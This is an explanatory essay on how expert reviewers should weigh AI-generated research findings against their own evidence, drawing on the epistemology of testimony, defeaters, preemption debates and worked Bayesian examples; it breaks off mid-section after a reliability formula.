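# How expert reviewers should weigh AI-generated research claims against their own evidence

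## The reviewer's problem and the concepts it needs

Researchers now use AI tools that search the scientific literature, analyse datasets and write up the results as findings. Sometimes a finding contradicts what a competent specialist has good reason to believe, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. This report calls that person the reviewer, who may be a referee, an editor, a collaborator or the scientist who ran the tool. The decision draws on the philosophy of testimony and evidence and on elementary probability.

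In an invented example, a biologist has spent three years studying whether a certain protein contributes to a disease. When she removed the protein from mice, the disease took its usual course. She also measured it in patients and healthy volunteers and found no difference. She then receives an AI-generated report concluding that the protein causes the disease, with a dozen citations and a new analysis of a public genetic dataset she has never worked with.

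A reviewer needs to decide how much weight an AI-generated report deserves before she has checked any of it, whether her own results give her enough reason to reject it, and, if they do, what check could make it reasonable to accept. The answers can vary independently. For example, she might give the report considerable weight but still reject it because her experiments weigh more, and she might also be able to name an experiment that would change her mind.

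### What the tools hand over

A literature-search tool is an AI system that finds, reads, summarises and cites published work. It gives the biologist prose with references. She can look up any paper it cites, but she can't tell from the references which papers the search missed. An automated analysis tool writes code, runs it on data and reports the results. It gives her the code, figures and usually a notebook, a document that keeps code, output and comments together.

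Some systems do both jobs. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that starts from a dataset and a research objective and runs for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it does up to ten search and analysis tasks, stores summaries of the results, and uses them to pick the next tasks. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. The system produces three or four reports in which every statement cites a publication or a notebook.

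A reviewer can trace any sentence in the reports to its origin, but she doesn't realistically have time to trace them all. Mitchener and colleagues estimate that a run represents about 4.1 months of expert work, assuming that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to complete an analysis notebook. They offer the figure as a measure of the labour saved, but reading and redoing everything behind the reports would take someone roughly as long.

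One Kosmos run produced a claim much like the one on the biologist's desk, that high blood levels of the protein SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart muscle. The analysis used Mendelian randomization, which treats inherited variants that raise or lower a protein as a natural experiment. A supporting step, meant to test whether the same variant affects both the protein level and the scarring, failed because the data files stored many p-values as zero, column names clashed when the code merged tables, and some required information was missing. Kosmos moved on to a different method without repairing the step. Human analysts working from the same data nevertheless got nearly the same effect size (−0.258, against −0.231 from Kosmos), and 31 of the 32 proteins that passed the significance threshold matched. But the proposed mechanism depended on a variant disrupting a particular binding site,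 and current databases predict no such site at that position.

A reviewer of that output has to assess a conclusion that a second analysis reproduced, a step that failed, and a mechanism with little evidence behind it. Asking only whether the tool is right would not let her distinguish among the three.

### Testimony, priors and odds

For the biologist, the bare statement that the protein causes the disease is testimony, a statement offered as true that a hearer may believe because of its source. A program doesn't give its word as a colleague does, but she faces the same kind of choice with both. She can take the conclusion on trust or check the papers and code behind it.

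The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two views of when a hearer is justified in trusting testimony. Reductionists require positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons cannot ultimately rest on testimony. Non-reductionists grant a presumptive right to believe what people say, which would explain why a traveller can accept a stranger's directions to the hotel. Critics reply that the same right would justify believing an anonymous blogger. Both camps also require that the hearer have no undefeated reason to think the statement false or unlikely. The biologist has three years of such reasons in her lab books, so neither theory lets her simply believe the report. The dispute matters more to a reviewer with no results of her own.

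Her prior is the probability she gives the causal claim before hearing the tool's report. It is low, largely because of her experiments. Odds express a probability as a ratio, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Her prior odds are her prior written this way.

The likelihood ratio measures the force of a piece of evidence. It states how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For the biologist, the evidence is the fact that the tool returned this report, and the ratio compares how probable such a report would be if the protein did cause the disease with how probable it would be if it didn't. Bayes' rule, which DanielLC, AstraSequi and Ruby give in its odds form in an entry on the forum LessWrong, joins these quantities:

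posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In symbols, with H for the claim and E for the evidence:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The posterior odds are the odds the reviewer should hold after taking the report into account. If the tool would have returned a causal story whether or not there was a cause, the likelihood ratio is 1 and her odds should not change.

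The rule is easy to misapply in two ways. The first is to mistake the likelihood, which is how strongly a hypothesis predicts the data, for the probability of the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls the term "likelihood" unfortunate. The second is double counting. The biologist's null results are already in her prior, so once she has multiplied by the likelihood ratio to get her posterior odds, she shouldn't mark the claim down again because of those results.

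### Defeaters

Philosophers often describe the same situation without numbers. A defeater is a reason that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, divides defeaters into two kinds and illustrates them with an example about testimony. Someone has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells him that not all swans are white. Herbert's statement is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the conclusion itself is false. Then Simon, whom the listener regards as very reliable, tells him that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is an undercutting defeater, which gives reason to doubt a claim's source or method without being evidence that the claim is false. It removes the listener's reason for believing Herbert, but an incompetent ornithologist might still be right by accident.

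The biologist's null results are a rebutting defeater for the report because they are evidence that the protein doesn't cause the disease. If she then opens the notebook and finds that the code matched patients to the wrong protein measurements, she also has an undercutting defeater. The error undermines the report's evidence but isn't itself evidence about whether the protein causes the disease.

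In terms of odds, a rebutting defeater is further evidence with a likelihood ratio below 1, which lowers the odds on the claim. An undercutting defeater instead moves the report's likelihood ratio towards 1. The faulty notebook therefore lowers the biologist's odds to what they were before the report, but no further.

Pollock also observes that rebuttal, unlike undercutting, is symmetrical. If the biologist's experiments count against the report, the report counts against her conclusion that there is no link. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, holds that if two equally reliable people disagree about whether it is raining, a listener with nothing else to go on should believe neither. The biologist would likewise have to suspend judgment if she thought the report exactly as good as her own work. But most real conflicts aren't ties, and defeat comes in degrees. The Internet Encyclopedia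 of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* distinguishes complete defeat, which leaves a belief unjustified, from partial defeat, which leaves it less justified. The same entry notes that a defeater can come before the evidence it defeats, so what a person already knows can stop later evidence from ever justifying a belief. The biologist is in this position because she finished her experiments before the report existed.

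*The No Defeater Clause* (Graf, 2025) defines a normative defeater as evidence that a person doesn't have but should have, such as an important letter lying unopened on her desk. A notebook attached to a report looks much like that letter. If the biologist accepted the causal claim without opening the notebook, and the notebook contained the matching error, then on this account her belief would be unjustified even though nothing she knew counted against it. Graf reports that other philosophers treat such lapses as professional or moral failures that leave the belief justified.

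A defeater of a defeater is a further reason that cancels a defeater, so that the original support counts again. Simon's remark cancels Herbert's testimony, so the earlier observations of white swans again support the conclusion that all swans are white. Similarly, the biologist might discover that her mice had made a closely related protein in place of the one she removed, which could have hidden an effect. She would still be right that the mice showed no change, but that finding would count much less against the claim. A similar flaw in her patient measurements would remove the rest of her evidence against it.

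Removing a defeater restores only the support the report had to begin with, so if that support was slight, the reviewer still has little reason to accept the claim. A correction also removes only the defeater it addresses. Correcting the notebook and getting the same answer would cancel the undercutting defeater, but it would not weaken her null results.

A check is most useful to her when it is independent, meaning that its chance of wrongly passing a false claim does not depend on the error that produced the claim or on another check's error. Rerunning the tool's notebook would reproduce any fault in the public dataset, but a new experiment in her own laboratory would not. The SOD2 comparison falls in between because the human analysts did their own analysis of the same data. Their agreement with Kosmos is good evidence that the code is correct but poor evidence that the data are sound.

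### Higher-order evidence

Higher-order evidence is evidence about how well a person or tool has judged the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* introduces it with a pilot, Aisha, who works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying at an altitude where lack of oxygen impairs pilots' reasoning without their feeling it, and where they get such calculations right only half the time. Her altitude doesn't affect how much fuel is in the tank, but it would seem reckless to carry on over the Pacific. The biologist would be in a similar position if she learned that specialists in her field had wrongly rejected many reports like this one.

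This resembles undercutting defeat, except that Aisha has to doubt whether her gauges ever supported her conclusion. A person who learns that a red light is shining on a wall can still think that a red appearance is normally good evidence of a red wall, and that she responded to it properly at the time. Also, a colleague on the ground with the same figures as Aisha has no reason to share her doubt. Philosophers have no agreed definition of this kind of evidence, and they disagree about whether it should change Aisha's belief about the fuel at all.

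The higher-order evidence a reviewer is most likely to have about a tool is its track record. Mitchener and colleagues asked expert scientists to test 102 statements from three Kosmos reports, without showing them the code or papers behind each statement. The experts found 79.4% accurate. The rate was 85.5% for statements from data analysis and 82.1% for statements from the literature, but 57.9% for statements that combined the two. The percentages are consistent with 11 accurate statements out of 19 in that last group, so the 57.9% figure is rough. It still matters most to the biologist, because concluding "this protein causes this disease" from a genetic association and a dozen papers requires combining data with literature.

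These percentages give the share of the tool's statements that proved accurate. She can't use any of them as a likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, because that ratio depends partly on how often the tool would return a report like hers when no link exists, which she can't work out from an accuracy rate.

*Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* points out that one fact can be both ordinary evidence and higher-order evidence. The tool's opposite conclusion gives the biologist some reason to think the protein matters, and also some reason to wonder whether she has misread her own experiments.

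### Four answers to the case

On one view, if the tool is more reliable than the reviewer on questions of this type, she should defer to it and let its verdict replace her own reasons, including her null results. Philosophers call this preemption. The total evidence view treats the verdict as one reason to combine with all the others, so her experiments still count and the answer depends on how strong each item is. A third view is that she can use the report to decide what to check, but should give the claim no credit until its citations and code have passed. A fourth is that her own evidence entitles her to reject the claim unless something defeats that evidence. On either of the last two views, a biologist whose own results contradict the claim would turn it down. If the claim were about a protein she had never studied, only the third of these views would still give her a reason to do so.

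## The view that a reviewer should defer to a more reliable tool

Under preemption, the biologist should believe that the protein causes the disease solely because the tool reached that conclusion. That is a demanding requirement for someone with three years of results. But philosophers first developed the view for laypeople who consult experts, for whom it is much more plausible.

### The arguments for preemption

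The political philosopher Joseph Raz held that a legitimate authority's directives replace a subject's own reasons for acting. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, applies this idea to belief. On her account, an authority's belief gives me a reason that replaces my other reasons on the question and "is not simply added to them". Someone counts as my authority if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what she believes than by working it out myself. Zagzebski thinks even a person who trusts nobody without evidence of reliability should accept this condition.

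The main argument for preemption, the replacement of one's own reasons with an authority's judgment, is Raz's track-record argument, quoted in *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022), a survey critical of preemption. Suppose an authority makes fewer mistakes than I do on some type of question. If I always adopt its judgment, my error rate falls to the authority's. If I sometimes follow my own judgment instead, I will overrule correct verdicts more often than I correct wrong ones, and my error rate will fall between the authority's and my original one. Raz concludes that I can match the authority "only by allowing the authority's judgment to preempt mine altogether".

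Keren (2014), in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts preemption but rejects this defence of it, arguing that political authority and authority over belief differ too much for Raz's justification to carry over. His own argument, as Jäger presents it, begins with trust. A speaker who tells a listener something invites him to trust her. Trusting her means lowering his guard, which he hasn't done if he keeps weighing his own reasons, so accepting the invitation means setting those reasons aside. Jäger replies that this describes what complete trust involves without showing that complete trust is rational. A listener can trust a speaker partly and still give his own reasons some weight. The argument also applies poorly to AI tools, because a program doesn't invite trust the way a colleague does.

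Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, argue for preemption by appealing to undercutting defeat. When a layperson learns what an authority believes, she gains a reason to believe it too, and typically also a reason to think that the authority has already evaluated the layperson's evidence better than she could. The second reason undercuts her reliance on her own assessment. For example, a patient who has read web pages about his symptoms can usually assume that his doctor knows what they contain and understands it better. The pages may be accurate, but he no longer has good grounds for trusting his interpretation of them. Preemptionists add that if the doctor has already taken the symptoms into account, a patient who weighs them again alongside her diagnosis counts them twice.

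### From human authorities to AI tools

The philosopher Rico Hauswald argues that some AI systems are "artificial epistemic authorities". An epistemic authority is a source much better placed than oneself to know about some subject. Most definitions assume that an authority has beliefs and gives testimony, and AI systems probably do neither. Bell (2026) reports in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that Hauswald therefore redefines an authority as anything whose indications of the truth are strong enough that a person should believe them. Bell objects that this reduces authority to mere reliability, since tree rings would then be authorities on the age of trees.

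This reduction does little harm to the track-record argument, which uses only error rates. Zagzebski's account is similarly broad. According to a review of her 2012 book, *Epistemic Authority*, she allows an object or even a strategy to be an authority. Bell's objection does more damage to an AI version of Constantin and Grundmann's argument. Tree rings don't evaluate anyone's evidence, so a gardener with a dated planting record has no reason to think that the rings have taken it into account. Similarly, a reviewer needs some reason to think that the tool has processed her evidence, and has done it better than she did. The biologist has no such reason if her null results are still only in her lab books.

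Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, defines "AI preemptionism" as applying Zagzebski's thesis to the output of a recognised AI authority in a given domain at a given time. He rejects this view and prefers to treat a tool's output as one reason among others. He says the view is appealing because some AI systems with a narrow task don't get tired, lack certain human biases, improve faster than a person can, and have no career interests. He admits that large language models have biases of their own, such as answering a multiple-choice question differently when the order of the options changes.

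### What the error rates imply

A simple calculation can test the track-record argument. Suppose a tool answers 90% of a set of yes/no questions correctly, an expert answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent, meaning the tool is no more likely to fail on the questions she gets wrong than on the others. The tool alone is right in 27% of cases (0.9 × 0.3), and the expert alone in 7% (0.1 × 0.7). They therefore disagree in 34% of cases, and the tool is right in about 79% of those (27/34).

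Raz's warning against deferring only some of the time also applies here. The expert is right 90% of the time if she always adopts the tool's answer, but only 80% of the time if she keeps her own answer in a randomly chosen half of their disagreements.

But the result depends on which of the two is more reliable. Suppose this expert is right 97% of the time on some type of question, and the tool is still right 90% of the time. They disagree in about 12% of cases, and she is right in about 78% of those. Deferring to the tool would lower her accuracy from 97% to 90%.

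| Tool's accuracy | Expert's accuracy | Share of cases in which they disagree | Share of disagreements in which the tool is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 34% | 79% |
| 80% | 78% | 33% | 53% |
| 90% | 97% | 12% | 22% |

The middle row uses the two figures from Jäger's example of a gap too small to make anyone an authority. With those figures, the better source is only slightly more useful than a coin toss when the two disagree.

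A reviewer who is right about 70% of the time overall can be right 97% of the time within her specialty, if a fifth of the questions fall within it and she gets 63% of the rest right. Going by overall scores, she should always defer to a tool that is right 90% of the time. But if the tool is equally accurate inside and outside her specialty, deferring only outside it would make her right about 91% of the time overall, and 97% rather than 90% of the time within it. The relevant comparison is therefore how reliable she and the tool are on the kind of question under review, and editors usually choose a referee because the claim falls within her specialty. A tool's average can mislead too. Kosmos was noticeably less accurate on statements that combined data with literature than on its other statements.

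Zagzebski could accept all this, because her condition for authority already compares two people on a particular question. On the 97% questions, the tool isn't the expert's authority. That protects the thesis, but the reviewer must then estimate her own reliability and the tool's on questions like the one in front of her before she knows whether the thesis applies.

When two sources disagree, the one that is more reliable on that kind of question is more likely to be right, even if their errors are not independent. If the tool failed only on questions that the 70% expert also got wrong, it would be right in every disagreement. If the two never failed together, it would be right in 75% of them. The 97% expert would be right in 77% of her disagreements with the tool if they never failed together, and in all of them if she failed only on questions that the tool also got wrong.

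The argument has a gap, however. When the 90% tool and the 70% expert agree, they are right in 63 out of 66 cases, or about 95%. When they disagree, the tool is right in about 79%. An expert who had discarded her own view would be 90% confident either way, which is too low when they agree and too high when they disagree. Jäger reports a similar argument by Katherine Dormandy, that an authority's verdict together with an independent supporting reason makes a claim more probable than the verdict alone. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz, in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, also argue formally that preemption is false on reasonable assumptions about reliability. The track-record argument therefore supports adopting the more reliable source's answer, but not discarding one's own reasons. The difference matters to a reviewer deciding whether a claim is secure enough to build on or needs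 another month of checks.

### Lange's objections

Lange takes over three standard objections to preemption and argues that each gets worse when the authority is an AI system.

One problem is uncritical deference. A user may have good reasons that the authority never considered. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who calculated as a trainee pilot that he should fly at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense and, without explaining why, told him to fly another route at 5,500 feet. Bocheński obeyed, though he had no way of knowing whether the instructor had considered his reasons. Lange thinks AI users are even more likely to assume that the system has already considered what they know, because its statistical record makes it look infallible.

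The preemptionist's best reply is to limit which questions an authority has authority over. Jäger reports that Constantin and Grundmann imagine an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye. A layperson looks up on a clear evening and can't see it. Her method for settling the question is at least as good as the astronomer's, so the question no longer falls within his authority and she may weigh her own observation. Jäger finds this odd, because by the same rule the astronomer would lose his authority if she saw the comet exactly where he said it would be. Even if the reply works, it exempts people like the biologist. If her experiments test the causal claim at least as well as the tool's genetic analysis does, then on this account she has no duty to set them aside.

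Another objection is that preemption can entrench bad beliefs. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey points out that someone raised among extremists will choose extremists as authorities, and preemption then gives him no way to reject what they teach. Lange argues that AI systems can trap people less visibly, since they can shape what a user reads. They also lack the cues that usually reveal a failing expert, such as hesitation or reasoning that others can inspect.

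Jäger observes that Lackey's case works only if believing someone to be an authority is enough to make him one. If an authority must actually be more reliable, the extremists were never authorities, though that is little help to a person who can't tell whether they are reliable. More practically, Grundmann (2021) argues in *Preemptive Authority* that preemption still lets laypeople reject some outrageous expert judgments, though never merely because they are outrageous, since some outrageous judgments are true. In Jäger's summary, the permitted grounds include disagreement among authorities, mistakes in logic, and conflict with what other disciplines have established.

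This reply works better for research tools than for a diagnostic system that returns a single label. The notebook from the SOD2 run recorded the step that failed, so a reviewer could find it without relying on any opinion about heart disease. The reply works less well for literature search, because a reviewer who checks the tool's conclusion against papers the tool selected may never see the evidence it missed.

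Gross errors raise a related difficulty. Zagzebski wants a patient to stop trusting a doctor who suddenly prescribes 4,000 pills a day, but Forrai argues in *Episztemikus tekintély* that her theory doesn't explain why such a mistake should count against the doctor's authority, and that the one solution proposed so far fails. The biologist faces the same problem, because if she has set aside everything she knows about the protein, she has lost much of what would let her recognise a terrible answer about it.

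The remaining objection is that preemption deprives people of their own grounds for belief. Lange describes a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without knowing which features the system weighed most heavily, and who stops considering her own medical reasoning. She ends up dependent on the system and understands less than before. As Jäger reports, Zagzebski answers that replacing one's reasons doesn't mean ignoring them. The doctor can remember her reasoning without basing her belief on it, although some critics doubt that people are psychologically able to do this. Constantin and Grundmann could add that she gives up only an assessment she was no longer justified in relying on. If the system later proved faulty, that discovery would be a defeater of a defeater, and her old reasons would count again.

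Deferring to a more reliable tool seems reasonable when forming a private belief. It is less satisfactory for a referee, who has to give an editor reasons that other people can examine. If a referee recommended acceptance only because the tool is usually right, the editor would learn nothing more than the tool's accuracy figures could have shown.

### Whether an AI tool can be an expert

Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, reject the assumption that high accuracy makes an AI system an expert. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the knower's intellectual abilities. On the accounts they use, expertise requires a connection with understanding that AI systems lack, and abilities that these systems don't display. According to *New Publication*, a notice from IBME, a biomedical ethics institute at the University of Zurich, the paper's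 conclusion also covers large language models and leaves AI systems with at most "weak authority" in certain contexts.

A preemptionist who relies on error rates can accept nearly all of this. If a tool is right in 79% of disagreements, that rate holds whether or not the tool understands anything. Understanding matters more when nobody has measured the tool on the kind of question at issue. A specialist who understands her field can often tell that a case is unusual and admit that she doesn't know. If a tool can't do that, its past accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on unusual cases, and a result that contradicts years of careful experiments may well be one.

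Ferrario and his co-authors also argue that when a person successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking, the pair can become both an expert and an authority. If so, the authority might be the biologist and the tool together. Preemption would then make little sense as advice to her, because her own reasons are part of what makes the pair an authority.

### Whether the argument reaches an expert reviewer

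Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, is more open to deference. She asks when people may rely on opaque AI, meaning systems that reach answers in ways the relevant people can't follow, and she models this on the layperson's reliance on experts. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in the 1980s that a layperson can be justified in deferring to an expert whose reasoning he can't follow. Ross draws three conditions from Hardwig: the layperson hasn't done the reasoning himself, isn't capable of doing it, and can't assess the expert's evidence or see how it supports the conclusion.

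Her versions for AI require more than a comparison of accuracy. They apply only when neither people nor transparent models have performed the task at the required scale, transparent models couldn't practically perform it, and nobody can satisfactorily explain the opaque model in the time available. When a decision could do harm, she would also weigh the benefit of success against the harm from failure and from leaving the task undone.

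Ross then asks how anyone could know that an opaque system deserves such reliance. Laypeople who trust human experts depend on bodies that grant and revoke credentials, and on many independently trained experts reaching the same opinion. Ross says credentials for AI are at an early stage, and she suggests there may be no better test than whether several opaque models with different designs and training data converge on one answer. A single report from one tool, like the one the biologist received, doesn't pass that test.

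The biologist also doesn't meet Hardwig's conditions for most of the claim. She has done the mouse and patient experiments, is competent to do them, and can judge what they show. The tool's scale gives it some advantage, since no referee is going to read 1,500 papers. But she would usually have time to open the notebook or read the few papers on which the conclusion mainly depends.

Some preemptionists would extend their view beyond laypeople. Grundmann, in *How to Respond Rationally to Peer Disagreement*, argues that a preemption view handles disagreements between equals better than weighing the total evidence does, and better than giving both opinions equal weight. A tool that was more reliable than specialists on their own questions would also be right in most of its disagreements with them. But an expert has evidence of her own that the tool may never have seen, and the competence to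 find out whether it did, both of which a layperson usually lacks.

The biologist is also a layperson for part of the report, because she has never worked with the public genetic dataset and may not know how to judge an analysis of it. If the tool had a good record on such analyses, she could reasonably defer to it on whether the dataset shows an association between the protein and the disease. She would still have to decide how much an association she can't assess should change her view on a causal question she has spent three years testing.

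## The view that the claim should be weighed with all other evidence

The biologist could treat the tool's conclusion as one more piece of evidence, alongside the results from her mice, her patient measurements and the papers she has read. On this approach, called the total evidence view, she considers what all the evidence supports together, without deciding in advance that either the tool's judgment or her own should prevail.

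The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends the view in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), which deals with disagreements between equals who share the same evidence. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture. The proof is sound, but one colleague after another examines it and says it fails. Kelly thinks she should become less confident, because she knows that mathematicians sometimes make mistakes they can't see. But the proof still counts as evidence, and how much her confidence should fall depends on how strong the proof is and how many competent people have independently rejected it. Kelly doesn't think there is a general rule for which of the two matters more.

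He also compares other people's judgments to litmus paper. Red litmus paper is evidence of acid because acid reliably turns it red, and a good forecaster's prediction of rain is evidence of rain for a similar reason. The comparison suits AI tools well because a reviewer only has to estimate how closely a tool's reports follow the truth.

### Experts as advisors

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, compares experts to witnesses at a trial. Jurors often hear experts from both sides, and they weigh that testimony with everything else before reaching a verdict. A jury would have little to do if an expert's word settled the matter. Lackey thinks people should always treat experts as advisors in this way, however much more the experts know.

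Lackey therefore has to answer the track-record argument, that people who always follow a more reliable source make fewer mistakes. Zagzebski supports it with experiments in which subjects predict the next colour of a flashing light that is green, for example, 75% of the time. Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green in only about three-quarters of the trials, which would make them right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Lackey replies that people could match the rats without setting any reasons aside, if they gave the authority's word enough weight to outweigh their other evidence every time. She adds that some policies would do better than the rats', such as following an authority except when one knows it is wrong, or except when its claim is highly doubtful.

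If a reviewer defers to an authority except when she knows it is wrong, the exception can't do any harm, but only because nobody can know something false. Making an exception for claims she doubts can do harm, because on a yes/no question it improves her accuracy only if more than half of the verdicts she overrules are wrong, and a strong feeling of doubt doesn't guarantee that.

Lackey also expects an expert to be able to answer questions. In her example, an oncologist called Matilda tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on the word of a competent colleague who had no time to describe the test results. Lackey accepts that Matilda may know the diagnosis, but thinks she shouldn't assert it as an expert because she couldn't respond to a challenge. A referee who passed a tool's conclusion to an editor without opening the notebook would be in the same position.

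Lackey suggests that when experts disagree, a layperson can judge them partly by how clearly they explain the issues and how well they listen. Judging AI tools this way would be a mistake, because a language model's answers can be clear and patient whether or not they are right. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) also cites evidence that a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer. A reviewer can still use the explanation as a list of things to check.

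Jäger calls Lackey an uncompromising critic of preemption because she thinks it is never appropriate. He and Dormandy are more moderate and allow it in some cases, such as when a person is clueless about a question and knows the authority is highly reliable. Preempting and weighing hardly differ in that case, because the person has nothing of her own to weigh. Jäger is also concerned with understanding. A good teacher wants pupils to see where their reasons go wrong, and pupils who replace those reasons with the teacher's verdict never find out. Likewise, a biologist who compares the genetic analysis with her null results may discover why they conflict.

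In Dormandy's version, only supporting reasons can add to an authority's verdict. Contrary reasons have no force because a real authority has already dealt with them. If a contrary reason does keep some force, Dormandy concludes that the source is less than an authority, as a supervisor may be for an advanced doctoral student. So on this account, the biologist's null results count only if the tool isn't an authority for the biologist on this question.

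### Lange's conditions for withholding deference

Lange applies this view to AI, treating a tool's output as a "contributory reason" that the user weighs with her other reasons. He lists four situations in which she should not defer to the tool or should reconsider deferring to it.

One condition is domain mismatch, where the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated. A tool might have a good record of finding genetic associations but no record of identifying causes. Another is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors. If the biologist found that the code had matched patients to the wrong protein measurements, she would want to know whether the tool often makes that error. Lange also tells users to hold back when a comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees. On this protein, the biologist may be that authority. The remaining condition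 is that the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider. Null results that exist only in her lab books clearly qualify. Published ones might too, since a search tool can miss a paper.

If none of these conditions holds, Lange's user defers to the tool. That default is closer to preemption than the phrase "contributory reason" suggests. Suppose a reviewer has a modest reason against a claim, and the tool has already taken that reason into account. She would apparently accept the claim anyway. If she weighed all the evidence, she would at least be less confident than someone without that reason.

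The conditions also don't specify how much the output should count once she has stopped deferring. A report produced without her null results may still be worth something. Lange suggests that she either weigh her reasons against the tool's conclusion or give them to the tool and ask again. But if the new output matches her view, the results she supplied may be the reason, so she shouldn't treat it as fresh support for them.

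The default may seldom apply to research tools. Lange thinks few current systems qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to notice when one of the four conditions arises. He considers narrow medical-imaging tools that have gone through rigorous clinical validation to be among the closest. A tool that will search any literature or analyse any dataset falls far short of that standard, so a reviewer has to estimate how much weight each of its reports deserves.

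### Hume, Price and the lottery

Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about how much testimony an improbable claim needs. In "Of Miracles", part of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, David Hume held that testimony cannot establish a miracle unless it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false than for the event to have happened. Even then, he thought we should subtract the weaker evidence from the stronger and believe only as firmly as the remainder allows.

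Bayes' rule yields a similar comparison. The report makes the claim more probable than not exactly when

P(H) × P(E | H) > P(not-H) × P(E | not-H)

The left side is the probability that the claim is true and the source reports it. The right side is the probability that the claim is false and the source reports it.

Earman, in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, accepts that the Bayesian apparatus clarifies Hume's argument but denies that it supports his conclusion that no testimony can make a miracle credible. According to *Hume, miracles, and probabilities*, which defends a different reading, Earman considers the first part of Hume's maxim trivial and the second nonsensical. The Bayesian version shows why someone might think so. The inequality above follows from the definition of probability. Calculating the posterior odds already weighs the testimony against the improbability of the event, so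 a further deduction would count that improbability twice. Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, calls Earman's attack "abusive and merciless" and thinks Hume's essay, though flawed, is much better than Earman allows.

A reviewer can learn from one of Hume's early critics without settling what Hume meant. Richard Price, the minister who arranged the publication of Bayes's work after Bayes died, pointed out that people readily believe reports of very improbable things, such as a newspaper's report of which ticket won a lottery.

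Suppose the lottery has a million tickets, the newspaper prints the right number 99% of the time, and its misprints are equally likely to land on any losing ticket. The prior probability that a given ticket won is one in a million. But if that ticket lost, the chance that the newspaper printed its number by mistake is about one in a hundred million. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 99 million, and a reader should be 99% confident in the printed number. Internet Infidels, a secularist website, uses a similar comparison to support Hume. People usually report lottery wins only when someone has won, whereas they often report miracles that never happened.

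A report of something with a low prior probability can still be credible, unless false reports of that kind are too common. Suppose a tool screens 2,000 proteins, one of which causes a disease, and names the right one half the time. If its mistakes fall evenly on the other proteins, the likelihood ratio for whichever protein it names is about 2,000. If they cluster on famous proteins that thousands of papers mention, the ratio for a famous protein could be far smaller. A biologist reviewing a claim about one protein would also want to know whether the tool picked it from a long list or was asked about it alone.

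She should also avoid a prior of zero, however many null results she has. Multiplying zero odds by any likelihood ratio gives zero, so no later evidence could change her mind.

### A surprising report in numbers

Suppose the biologist gives the causal claim a prior probability of 1%, and someone has asked the tool about this protein alone. She thinks the tool would assert such a claim with probability 80% if it were true and 5% if it were false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 16 (0.80/0.05). Her prior odds were 1 to 99, so her posterior odds are 16 to 99, or a probability of about 14%.

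The probability is low because few claims like this one are true. Out of 10,000 such claims, only 100 would be true, and the tool would assert 80 of them. It would also assert one in twenty of the 9,900 false ones, or 495. Only 80 of its 575 assertions would therefore be true.

In practice she wouldn't be sure the tool is this good. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that it behaves as described, and a 20% chance that it is a poor tool, which asserts claims like this 30% of the time whether they are true or false. The table shows how many assertions she should expect in 10,000 such cases.

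| | Claim true | Claim false | All assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool | 64 | 396 | 460 |
| Poor tool | 6 | 594 | 600 |
| Total | 70 | 990 | 1,060 |

The claim about the protein is true in 70 of the 1,060 cases, so this one report raises its probability from 1% to only about 6.6%. The tool is good in 460 of those cases, so the same report lowers her trust in it from 80% to about 43%.

The 6.6% already includes her loss of trust in the tool, so marking the claim down again for that reason would count the same surprise twice. If she later learned for certain that the claim was true, her trust in the tool should rise to about 91% (64/70). If she learned that the claim was false, her trust should fall to 40% (396/990).

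### Why a surprising claim lowers trust in its source

Trust falls in this example because a poor tool is more likely than a good one to produce a surprising claim. The good tool produces claims like this in only 5.75% of cases, because nearly all of them are false, while the poor tool produces them in 30%. People reason similarly about a stranger who reports seeing a leopard in a suburban garden. He might be right, but a joker or a man with bad eyesight is more likely to say so than a careful observer.

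The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann set out a simple version of this reasoning in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*. In their model a reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one asserts the claim with a fixed probability *a*, whether or not it is true. If *h* is the prior probability of the claim and *r* is the initial probability that the source is reliable, then after the source asserts the claim:

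P(reliable | report) = hr / [hr + a(1 − r)]

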